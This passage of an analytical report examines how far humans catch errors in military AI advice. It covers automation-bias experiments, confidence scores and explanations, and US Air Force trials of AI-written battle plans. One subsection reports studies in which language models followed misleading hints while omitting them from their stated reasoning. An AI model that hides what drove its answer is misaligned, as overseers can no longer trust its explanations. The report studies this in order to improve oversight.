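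The officials also had more time than Petrov. If the missiles on his screen had been real, he could not have delayed their arrival. A cargo ship travelling at, say, 14 knots covers 28 nautical miles in two hours, and aircraft can find it again. Unless the ship was about to reach a port, much of the pressure to board it at once came from the force's own choices. The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, so it is unknown how soon it would have reached port.

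Delay also had different effects in the two cases. While Petrov withheld his confirmation, his superiors had no reason to act. By the time officials examined the report on the ship, aircraft were flying and a boarding party was getting ready, so the operation would have gone ahead unless someone stopped it. Checking the report a day earlier would have wasted less effort and taken less courage.

It is also unclear why the officials looked at the intelligence. They may have been following a routine that requires a review before any boarding, in which case the system of checks worked, although late. Or one person may have found the claim odd and asked to see more, in which case the outcome depended on who was on duty, as it did in 1983. CNN's account, as other outlets relay it, fits either explanation.

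### How many errors go unnoticed?

Two successes are very weak evidence of how often people catch such errors. The public would know of the same two cases whether people had stopped two false reports out of two or two out of 200.

Some mistakes are also much easier to discover than others. A boarding party that opened the containers would have exposed the error about the ship within hours. A missile strike can destroy the evidence that the target was wrong, and no one may ever check a false statement that only adds to the evidence in someone's file. Even dramatic cases can stay secret for years, as the Soviet alarm did until the 1990s.

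The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but its summary omits how many there were and how people found them. Opportunities for error are growing. The Jerusalem Post quotes a Pentagon memo from January 2026 setting out the aim of giving AI models to three million civilian and military personnel at every level of classification. The Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler notes that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The check that stopped the boarding in one command may therefore not exist in another. To estimate how many errors get through, the Pentagon would need to trace a random sample of AI-assisted reports back to their sources, including reports that nobody had doubted.

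## Experiments on when people follow or reject machine advice

Incidents like those in Gaza and Minab show that people can accept bad advice, but not how often they do. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and choose when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Participants are mostly civilians or students, though some recent studies have recruited cadets, soldiers and senior officers.

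### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

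Participants began with five practice rounds that had clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to look. After they answered, a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. They received no advice in about one round in nine. The instructions said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested.

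The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, however well tested it sounded. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are close to guessing can reasonably switch to the answer of an adviser described as well tested, so not every switch to a wrong answer is automation bias.

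### How knowledge of AI changed reliance

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from a short quiz, their familiarity with AI and their experience of using it. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% further up the scale and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

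The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it counts switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. It also includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Random advice agrees about half the time, so when the AI disagreed, participants must have switched at roughly twice the rate shown.

The drop at the top of the scale is based on few people. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The evidence that knowledge helped is stronger for participants who had done badly during practice. They used AI advice correctly only about half the time if they knew little about AI, but nearly 70% of the time if they knew a lot.

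People with less confidence in their own ability also switched their answers more often. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The description of the AI's testing made a substantial difference only to people who already had above-average trust in AI. A good test report may therefore do little to persuade an officer who distrusts AI in general.

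### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

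| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted by a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice, 870 for both groups together |

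The first row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because about half the rounds in its denominator had correct advice. The third row excludes those rounds, which is the main reason its rates are about twice as high. It also adjusts for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

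The rejection rates in the second row are much harder to interpret. According to the paper, the analysis included only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, which would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The denominator therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

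Most of the recorded rejections of correct advice were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed. If the advice was correct in half of those 516 rounds, cadets were recorded as rejecting it in 229 of about 258, or 89%. For all of these to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer almost nine times in ten, yet they got 77% of the practice rounds right.

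Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but their figures do not establish this. The researchers acknowledge that people who keep their answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

The table below gives a rough estimate, from the same data, of how often each group would catch a wrong recommendation. The estimate assumes that first answers were as accurate in the test as during practice, when civilians got 52% right.

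| Out of 100 rounds with wrong AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was also wrong, so the AI agreed | 23 | 48 |
| First answer was right, but the person switched | 8 | 18 |
| First answer was right and the person kept it | 69 | 34 |

On this estimate, cadets would catch about twice as many wrong recommendations as civilians. Of their 35 percentage point advantage, 25 points come from recognising aircraft better and ten from resisting bad advice. Time pressure in the test probably lowered both groups' accuracy, so the exact split is uncertain.

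It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage comes from military education. They knew more about AI than the civilians did, and more of them studied science or engineering. They also took the survey three years later, when people had much more experience with chatbots. The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effects of its admissions process or the later survey date.

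The cadets' attitudes at least fit the idea of calibrated trust. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but less willing to assume it was accurate. The share of civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among cadets it was seven points smaller.

### Random disagreement in simulated drone strikes

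People deferred to a machine much more often in two experiments on simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online reversed 67.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

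These rates count only cases in which the machine disagreed, so they are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%. The task also left people very unsure, with average confidence of about 55% in their first answers. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them. In the first experiment, people were no more confident after reversing, so they seem to have given in without being convinced.

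The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. This is relevant to military software, which usually looks more like the text box.

Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". A commander may find it easier to accept advice to spare a target than advice to strike it. If so, a single figure for trust in AI would not show this difference.

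### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare*, a study with Israeli military personnel, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 people in two experiments. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations from the system reduced this aversion.

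One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that people often claim, without any empirical evidence, that automation bias is a problem in targeting. He argues they overlook how reluctant people can be to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

Despite the apparent conflict, the result could be consistent with the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's names, because someone can prefer human advice and still trust a machine too much. The experiments compared advice from AI with advice from human analysts, according to a reader's comment under the Schneier post. If soldiers approved 80% of strikes recommended by an analyst and 70% of those recommended by AI, when only half of each were justified, they would be more sceptical of the AI but still rely too heavily on both.

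Participants in an experiment, unlike Lavender's reviewers, can also act on their doubts without answering to a superior. The Israeli experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not naturally defer to machines, but weaker evidence of how soldiers behave when their organisation expects them to defer.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people closer to senior command. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. They read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. Features such as the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

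Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, but whether adversaries had the same technology made no difference.

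These ratings probably mix trust with moral approval. An officer can believe that a system works as designed and still oppose using it because it kills too many civilians. The officers had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the survey cannot show whether those who expressed little trust would catch more errors. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the stress of a crisis.

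Some people may disregard a system's advice without either trusting or distrusting it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. The results suggested that people working with a decision-support system do not always take its data into account. A log showing that a commander opened a recommendation would therefore not prove that it influenced the decision.

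### What happens when people have less time

The aircraft experiments cannot isolate the effect of time pressure because the rounds differed in both viewing time and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Also, the harder rounds always came last, when participants may have been tired or bored. Two recent civilian studies varied time more directly.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. The instructions gave the system's true accuracy, 92.3%.

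The system's advice improved people's accuracy at every viewing time, and helped most when the viewing time was shortest. People relied on the system more when they had less time to look, which was reasonable because their own judgement got worse while the system stayed just as accurate. But they still struggled to correct the system when it was wrong. They also scored lower on average than the system alone, so they rejected more of its correct verdicts than its wrong ones. Their overrides therefore did more harm than good under the inequality at the start of this report, if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

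The evidence on system errors is limited because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effect. The researchers think participants did too well without help for the system to make much difference.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

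Researchers often measure this kind of influence by how far advice moves a person's estimate:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is their initial estimate, A is the advice and F is their final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. By a related measure, the experts in their own study gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

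The same effect could matter for estimates of civilian harm, because advice that an officer only partly accepts can still change whether a strike is approved. Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill 24 civilians, the software predicts four, and the limit for approval is 15. If the officer gives the software's prediction a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 18 and the strike exceeds the limit. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 14 and the strike can go ahead.

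Other research on time pressure has produced mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The effect probably depends on how hard the advice is to check and whether people think they can do the task faster themselves.

### Applying the results to a headquarters

In the experiments on aircraft, drone strikes, faces and tumour cells, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Military staff often see the machine's answer first, as the reviewers of Lavender's names and of the Minab site did. People who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the advice and may be reluctant to abandon it. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often headquarters staff accept a wrong recommendation.

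The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission like those some of Maven's users seem to have made, because participants never had to notice a problem the system had missed.

Cadets have never run a real headquarters. More experienced officers might know better when to doubt a target, and the pathologists with more professional experience did rely less on AI. But people learn most from experience when they find out whether they were right, and a commander may never find out who was inside a building. Senior officers may also have less recent practice with the details that would expose an error, as the aircraft's wing shape did for the cadets.

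No lives depended on these answers, and it is hard to predict how real danger would change them. In the Israeli experiments, people became more wary of AI as the expected collateral damage rose. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), however, found that participants in a different decision task took longer to decide when they had more at stake, but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the difference was not statistically significant. Extra time may not help much if people spend it looking for reasons to agree with the machine.

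The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while watch officers may work through the night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people who looked for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues. Fatigue did not make them worse at detecting threats with the cues, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. Colleagues may find it harder to challenge a tired officer who is wrong but sounds certain.

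The aircraft experiments also used advice that was wrong half the time, far more often than any force would knowingly accept. Participants in a short experiment have no time to develop the lax checking that Hawley warned of in Patriot crews.

Finally, each participant decided alone, whereas a commander usually has a staff. A group may catch more errors if one member has separate evidence and is willing to speak up. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams. Researchers could give a junior member contrary evidence and measure how often it reaches the person who decides, the step at which the crew of the Vincennes failed.

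## Whether explanations and confidence scores help people find errors

In the experiments on aircraft and drone strikes, the machine gave people an answer but no reasons. Many developers add reasons or a confidence score, hoping to help users notice wrong answers. Most studies of whether this works recruited civilians, such as students, online volunteers and doctors, so they are only indirect evidence about commanders.

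### Why a neural network has no list of reasons

A neural network turns an image into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The output might be a score for "missile launcher". Training sets the millions or billions of weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match the labels on the training examples, so nobody writes them by hand. An engineer can print out every weight and still not find one that means "it has a launch rail", because the calculation is spread across a huge number of weights that also affect the scores for other objects.

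Complicated software isn't always opaque in this way. Patriot had many rules, but British investigators could still find the criteria that the Tornado had met. Opacity also differs from secrecy, because someone with the right clearance can read a classified rule, but nobody has written down a network's reasons. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that even experts may struggle to understand such systems, and that ordinary users can't follow them even if they have the time.

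*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks that merge several kinds of data often rely on whichever input is easiest to learn from. Some models that take both pictures and text make little use of the picture. A target file that lists imagery and intercepts may therefore rest almost entirely on one of them, and the system's overall accuracy would not show which.

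Human analysts are not fully transparent either. War on the Rocks cites psychological research showing that people explain their own decisions less well than they think. But an officer can at least ask an analyst which photograph she looked at and when it was taken.

### What "94% confident" means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For a score of 94%, this means

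P(label is correct | score = 0.94) = 0.94

If a confidence score of 94% is calibrated, about 940 of every 1,000 targets with that score will be labeled correctly and 60 incorrectly, but the score doesn't show which 60. A network's raw scores are not automatically calibrated. Developers have to compare them with known answers and adjust them, and the calibration holds only for cases like the ones they used.

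On unfamiliar terrain, the network applies the same weights to images unlike those it trained on. It may still give a score of 94% when only 70% of its labels are correct. Probasco and colleagues give a similar civilian example, in which models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see that a system is doing worse.

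Deception can cause a larger error because the enemy chooses what the sensors detect. Suppose 100 objects each get a confidence score of 94%, and 94 of them are real launchers. If the enemy adds 94 decoys that get the same score, only 94 of the 194 objects, or 48%, are real.

The score also leaves out the age of the records. Suppose a label is 94% likely to be right if the underlying record is current, but one in five records of that age is out of date and therefore wrong. The chance that the label is right is then 0.94 × 0.8, or about 75%. In Minab the record was wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated image model would not have corrected the error unless someone had run the model on a recent image and compared the result with the record.

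Accurate scores may not help people much either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A recommender was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also labelled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and they learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. The researchers made the labels match these rates exactly, so that in every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were correct.

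The students accepted more advice when the labels showed high confidence. That was sensible, but it made them worse at catching the rare wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident". Overall, they accepted about seven wrong recommendations per 100 missions, the same as students who saw no labels. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which pilots who saw updated confidence levels were less prone to automation bias, but many of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

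### Explanations increase agreement more than detection

The undergraduates also completed half their missions with a more detailed display, which showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. When the recommender left out a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive student could see the mistake.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, some saw both and some saw neither.

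| Change in what people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: fuller display | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Vehicles: "highly" instead of "somewhat" confident | 87% → 91% | 74% → 64% |
| Cars: written explanations | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Cars: separate verdicts | 70% → 75% | 42% → 36% |
| Cars: both additions instead of neither | 68% → 77% | 44% → 35% |

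The fuller vehicle display helped students, who rejected correct advice less often, decided faster and caught just as many errors. The additions to the car listings mostly made people agree with the advice more often. Out of 100 decisions, people who saw both additions accepted about seven more correct recommendations than people who saw neither, but also two more wrong ones. The additions were therefore worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice is less than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That may be true of used cars, but it is unlikely for a strike on a building that could still be attacked the next day. The increase in wrong acceptances was statistically significant for the separate verdicts but not for the explanations. Every group did worse than it would have by accepting all the advice.

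The separate verdicts affected participants only when the verdicts matched; conflicting verdicts did not make people more careful. Participants treated matching verdicts as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was no more accurate in those cases. In a real headquarters, matching verdicts would be some evidence that the AI was right if they came from independent sensors.

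In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who had no experience with AI and read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical imaging, found that explanations helped when their quality matched that of the answer, but sound explanations for wrong answers misled people into accepting those answers.

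Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, nearly half of them from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft study. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the experiments, 92 radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's output. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

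The best military evidence is harder to interpret. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), explanations reduced algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel and led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security. Less aversion helps if the system is usually right and people have been rejecting good advice. But as the car study shows, people can become more willing to accept advice without getting better at recognising errors.

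### The cost of checking, and answering first

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced it only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Participants had to find a way through a maze, and tracing a marked path is much easier than finding one. By the same logic, a heatmap over a warehouse roof does little to help a targeting officer, who would still have to find out what is inside. A link to last week's photograph of the yard makes the recommendation easier to check.

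Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw ordinary explanations, and did about as well when the AI was right. But they found the process more demanding and trusted the system less, so a military that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the more effective design.

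Answering before seeing the AI's advice also has drawbacks. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes held too firmly to their own view when the AI disagreed, or relied on it too much later, after it had agreed with them. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias. In an experiment with 40 people who all answered first, the AI had more influence on those with less time for the final decision.

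In targeting, an analyst could describe a building from a recent image before seeing its database label. Someone who has to say what the building is, instead of confirming a label such as "naval facility", might notice a playground. A commander cannot do this for hundreds of targets, but analysts could do it for targets with old records or a high risk to civilians.

### Can a language model's written reasons be trusted?

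Language models can explain a recommendation in fluent prose, and this matters more as armed forces use them for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several such US programmes, including Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operational plans and test courses of action in simulated wargames.

Researchers often test whether an AI model accurately explains its answers by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model then switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate account of its reasons would mention it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this test in 2025. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that the written reasoning mentioned the hint on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for the Chinese model DeepSeek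 R1. The rates were lower on harder questions.

Many models write long working notes before their final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of these cases (20% to 95% depending on the model), words related to the hint appeared in the notes but not in the answer. In another 12%, they appeared in neither, so a user who saw only the answer would have found a trace of the hint in about a third of cases. These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords and could have missed paraphrases.

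One kind of hint was the model's own earlier answer. When models followed this hint, it appeared only in the notes in 72% of cases. A planning tool that repeats its first label for a building might likewise not mention the earlier label in its reasons.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about work at Redwood Research, repeated the test on 30 models, including several from 2026. All of them still followed some wrong hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. Encouragingly, all 30 models were more likely to disclose a hint when it was wrong. The measurements are shaky because they depended heavily on which AI model judged the text, and the project could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek R1. Companies also release only summaries of many newer models'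 notes.

The reasons a model states can be true even if it omits a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A commander can also use the reasons without knowing whether they produced the recommendation. For example, if a plan depends on a bridge that can carry tanks, an engineer can check the bridge. But even if every stated reason is true, an unstated one may have determined the recommendation.

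### Who benefits from explanation tools

Developers and testers have time to look for patterns across thousands of cases. If heatmaps show that a network responds to the concrete pads under missile launchers, developers can add training images of launchers on grass. One misleading heatmap matters much less to them than to an officer deciding on a single target. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers design most tools for analysing merged data with developers in mind and rarely test them on other users.

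Investigators can also rerun a system after an error. Du and colleagues restarted small language models 50 times from each step of their written solutions to mathematics problems. In one solution, two similar-looking steps each said there might be a mistake. Including the first did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while including the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that only read the text could not reliably identify the important steps. A solution with 100 steps needs about 5,000 reruns, which is feasible for an inquiry but not for an officer with two minutes to decide. Investigators of a mistaken strike could remove the database label from the input and see whether the recommendation changed.

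### What to show a commander

In an experiment on hiring that Romeo and Conti review, people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they knew it could make errors. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. They also checked less when the screen combined everything into one score, though their decisions were no worse. This suggests giving commanders a few specific facts that they can act on. For the warehouse listed as a rocket store, with invented details, these might be:

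| Fact on the screen | Example | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source dates | Function recorded in 2014, last compared with a new image in 2019 | Order a new comparison |
| Missing checks | No target vetting and no search of the no-strike list | Hold the target until staff have done both |
| Origin of the label | One database entry, repeated in three reports | Ask for independent evidence |
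| Tested error rate in similar conditions | 9 wrong out of 60 warehouses in dense cities | Decide whether 15% is acceptable for this strike |

Probasco and colleagues recommend testing systems under different operating conditions and telling users where they perform well or badly. The number of tests matters as much as the error rate. If a system makes no errors on 20 desert sites, its true error rate there could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If nobody has tested the system in terrain like that where it is being used, the screen should show "not tested" instead of an error rate from other terrain.

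## US Air Force trials of AI-written battle plans

A commander who doubts that a building stores rockets can order a new photograph of it. A battle plan is harder to check because it contains many claims, some about events that have not happened yet. Since 2024 the US Air Force has tested software that writes such plans, mostly in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In the most quoted result, 97% of one tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote.

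The trials break an air battle into small decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes an Air Force model with 52 such decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. DASH has covered three of the 13: what to do about an object, which weapon to use, and how to build a full course of action with supporting forces, routes and timing. In each trial, software developers spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools, which military battle managers try out in simulated battles.

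Most of the published results come from official releases. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first round, and the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) covers MASH, a later trial that combined all three decisions.

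| Trial | Task | Participants | Time | Number and quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about an object, such as attack or resupply it | Five software teams, US and Canadian battle managers | Average decision time fell to about a seventh | Three times as many valid answers, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon system for each target | Seven software teams, US battle managers | Under ten seconds per recommendation | 30 times as many options, with accuracy on par with people's |
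| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Seven software teams, US, Canadian and British operators | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Seven software teams, US Air Force and Space Force operators | Five or six taskings in the time one had taken by hand | No validity figure |

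### Where the 97% comes from

A NATO white paper also cites the DASH 3 figures, which come from Henley's release and from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the office behind the trials. The 97% figure is for the best tool only, while the 48% figure is for people's plans in general. The release gives no results for the other tools and no count of the plans written by people or by AI. If the best tool wrote only 30 plans and 29 were valid, its true rate of valid plans could be as low as about 83%.

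Ohlund also said the software was "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, but he said the software took less than one, so the two figures may refer to different tools.

Henley calls the plans viable and tactically valid without defining either term or naming the judges. Earlier trials give some idea of the standard. In DASH 1, the software had to respect limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available, and an assessment team compared the results. The U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* reports that in a forerunner in September 2024, members of the office running the trial judged speed, correctness and completeness. "Valid" in DASH 3 therefore probably meant that a plan could work with the forces and rules in the scenario, so a valid plan could still be a poor one.

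The people in DASH 3 also worked under unusual handicaps, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed them and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and often forgot or misremembered it. The software had the same pages, but the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

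These conditions make the gap a poor estimate of how the software would compare with an experienced staff doing familiar work. They are a fairer test of how the two would compare in a crisis, when a staff may well face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read.

### Plans that would not have worked

The evidence from DASH 2 was less favorable to the software. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran it, said that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed the flaws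 on the short development time.

Claude's remarks are compatible with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, because people made mistakes too. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the Air Force estimated that one fix would have raised this to more than 90%.

Henley writes that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could score well under those conditions and still send an infrared-guided weapon into cloud. The 97% result is therefore not evidence that developers solved the weather problem.

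### Why a plan is harder to judge than a target

No single fact settles whether a battle plan is good, whereas one recent photograph could have shown that the building in Minab was a school. In one hypothetical plan, two jets attack a radar site with help from a tanker and a jamming aircraft.

| Part of the plan | What could be wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | A closed runway makes the return flight too long | A planner with the fuel tables |
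| Weapon | The sensor cannot see through cloud | A weapons officer with the forecast |
| Support | Another mission already needs the jamming aircraft | Whoever schedules it |
| Enemy response | The enemy fires from a second, hidden site | Perhaps nobody until the attack |
| Intent | The commander needs the radar out for a week, but the plan disables it for an hour | The commander |

A plan can be unreliable even when each of its assumptions looks safe. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions, each 97% likely to hold, the chance that all 20 hold is only about 54%. The commander cannot check all 20 in the minute the software took to write the plan, and different people hold the knowledge needed to check them.

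MASH linked tools from different companies, which added another source of error because one tool's choice of action fed into the next tool's choice of weapon. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, the chain would be right about 73% of the time unless a later step caught an earlier mistake.

Commanders also get less feedback on their decisions about plans than on their decisions about targets. An inquiry can establish what a targeted building was, but nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have gone. Even a plan that succeeds may have been worse than one the staff never considered.

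### Options the commander does not see

Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans, so the tools ranked them by the commander's intent and the developing situation, according to Ohlund in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The ranking therefore largely determines which plans the commander considers. If the top five are all ways to bomb a bridge, the commander may never consider waiting until the enemy has crossed it.

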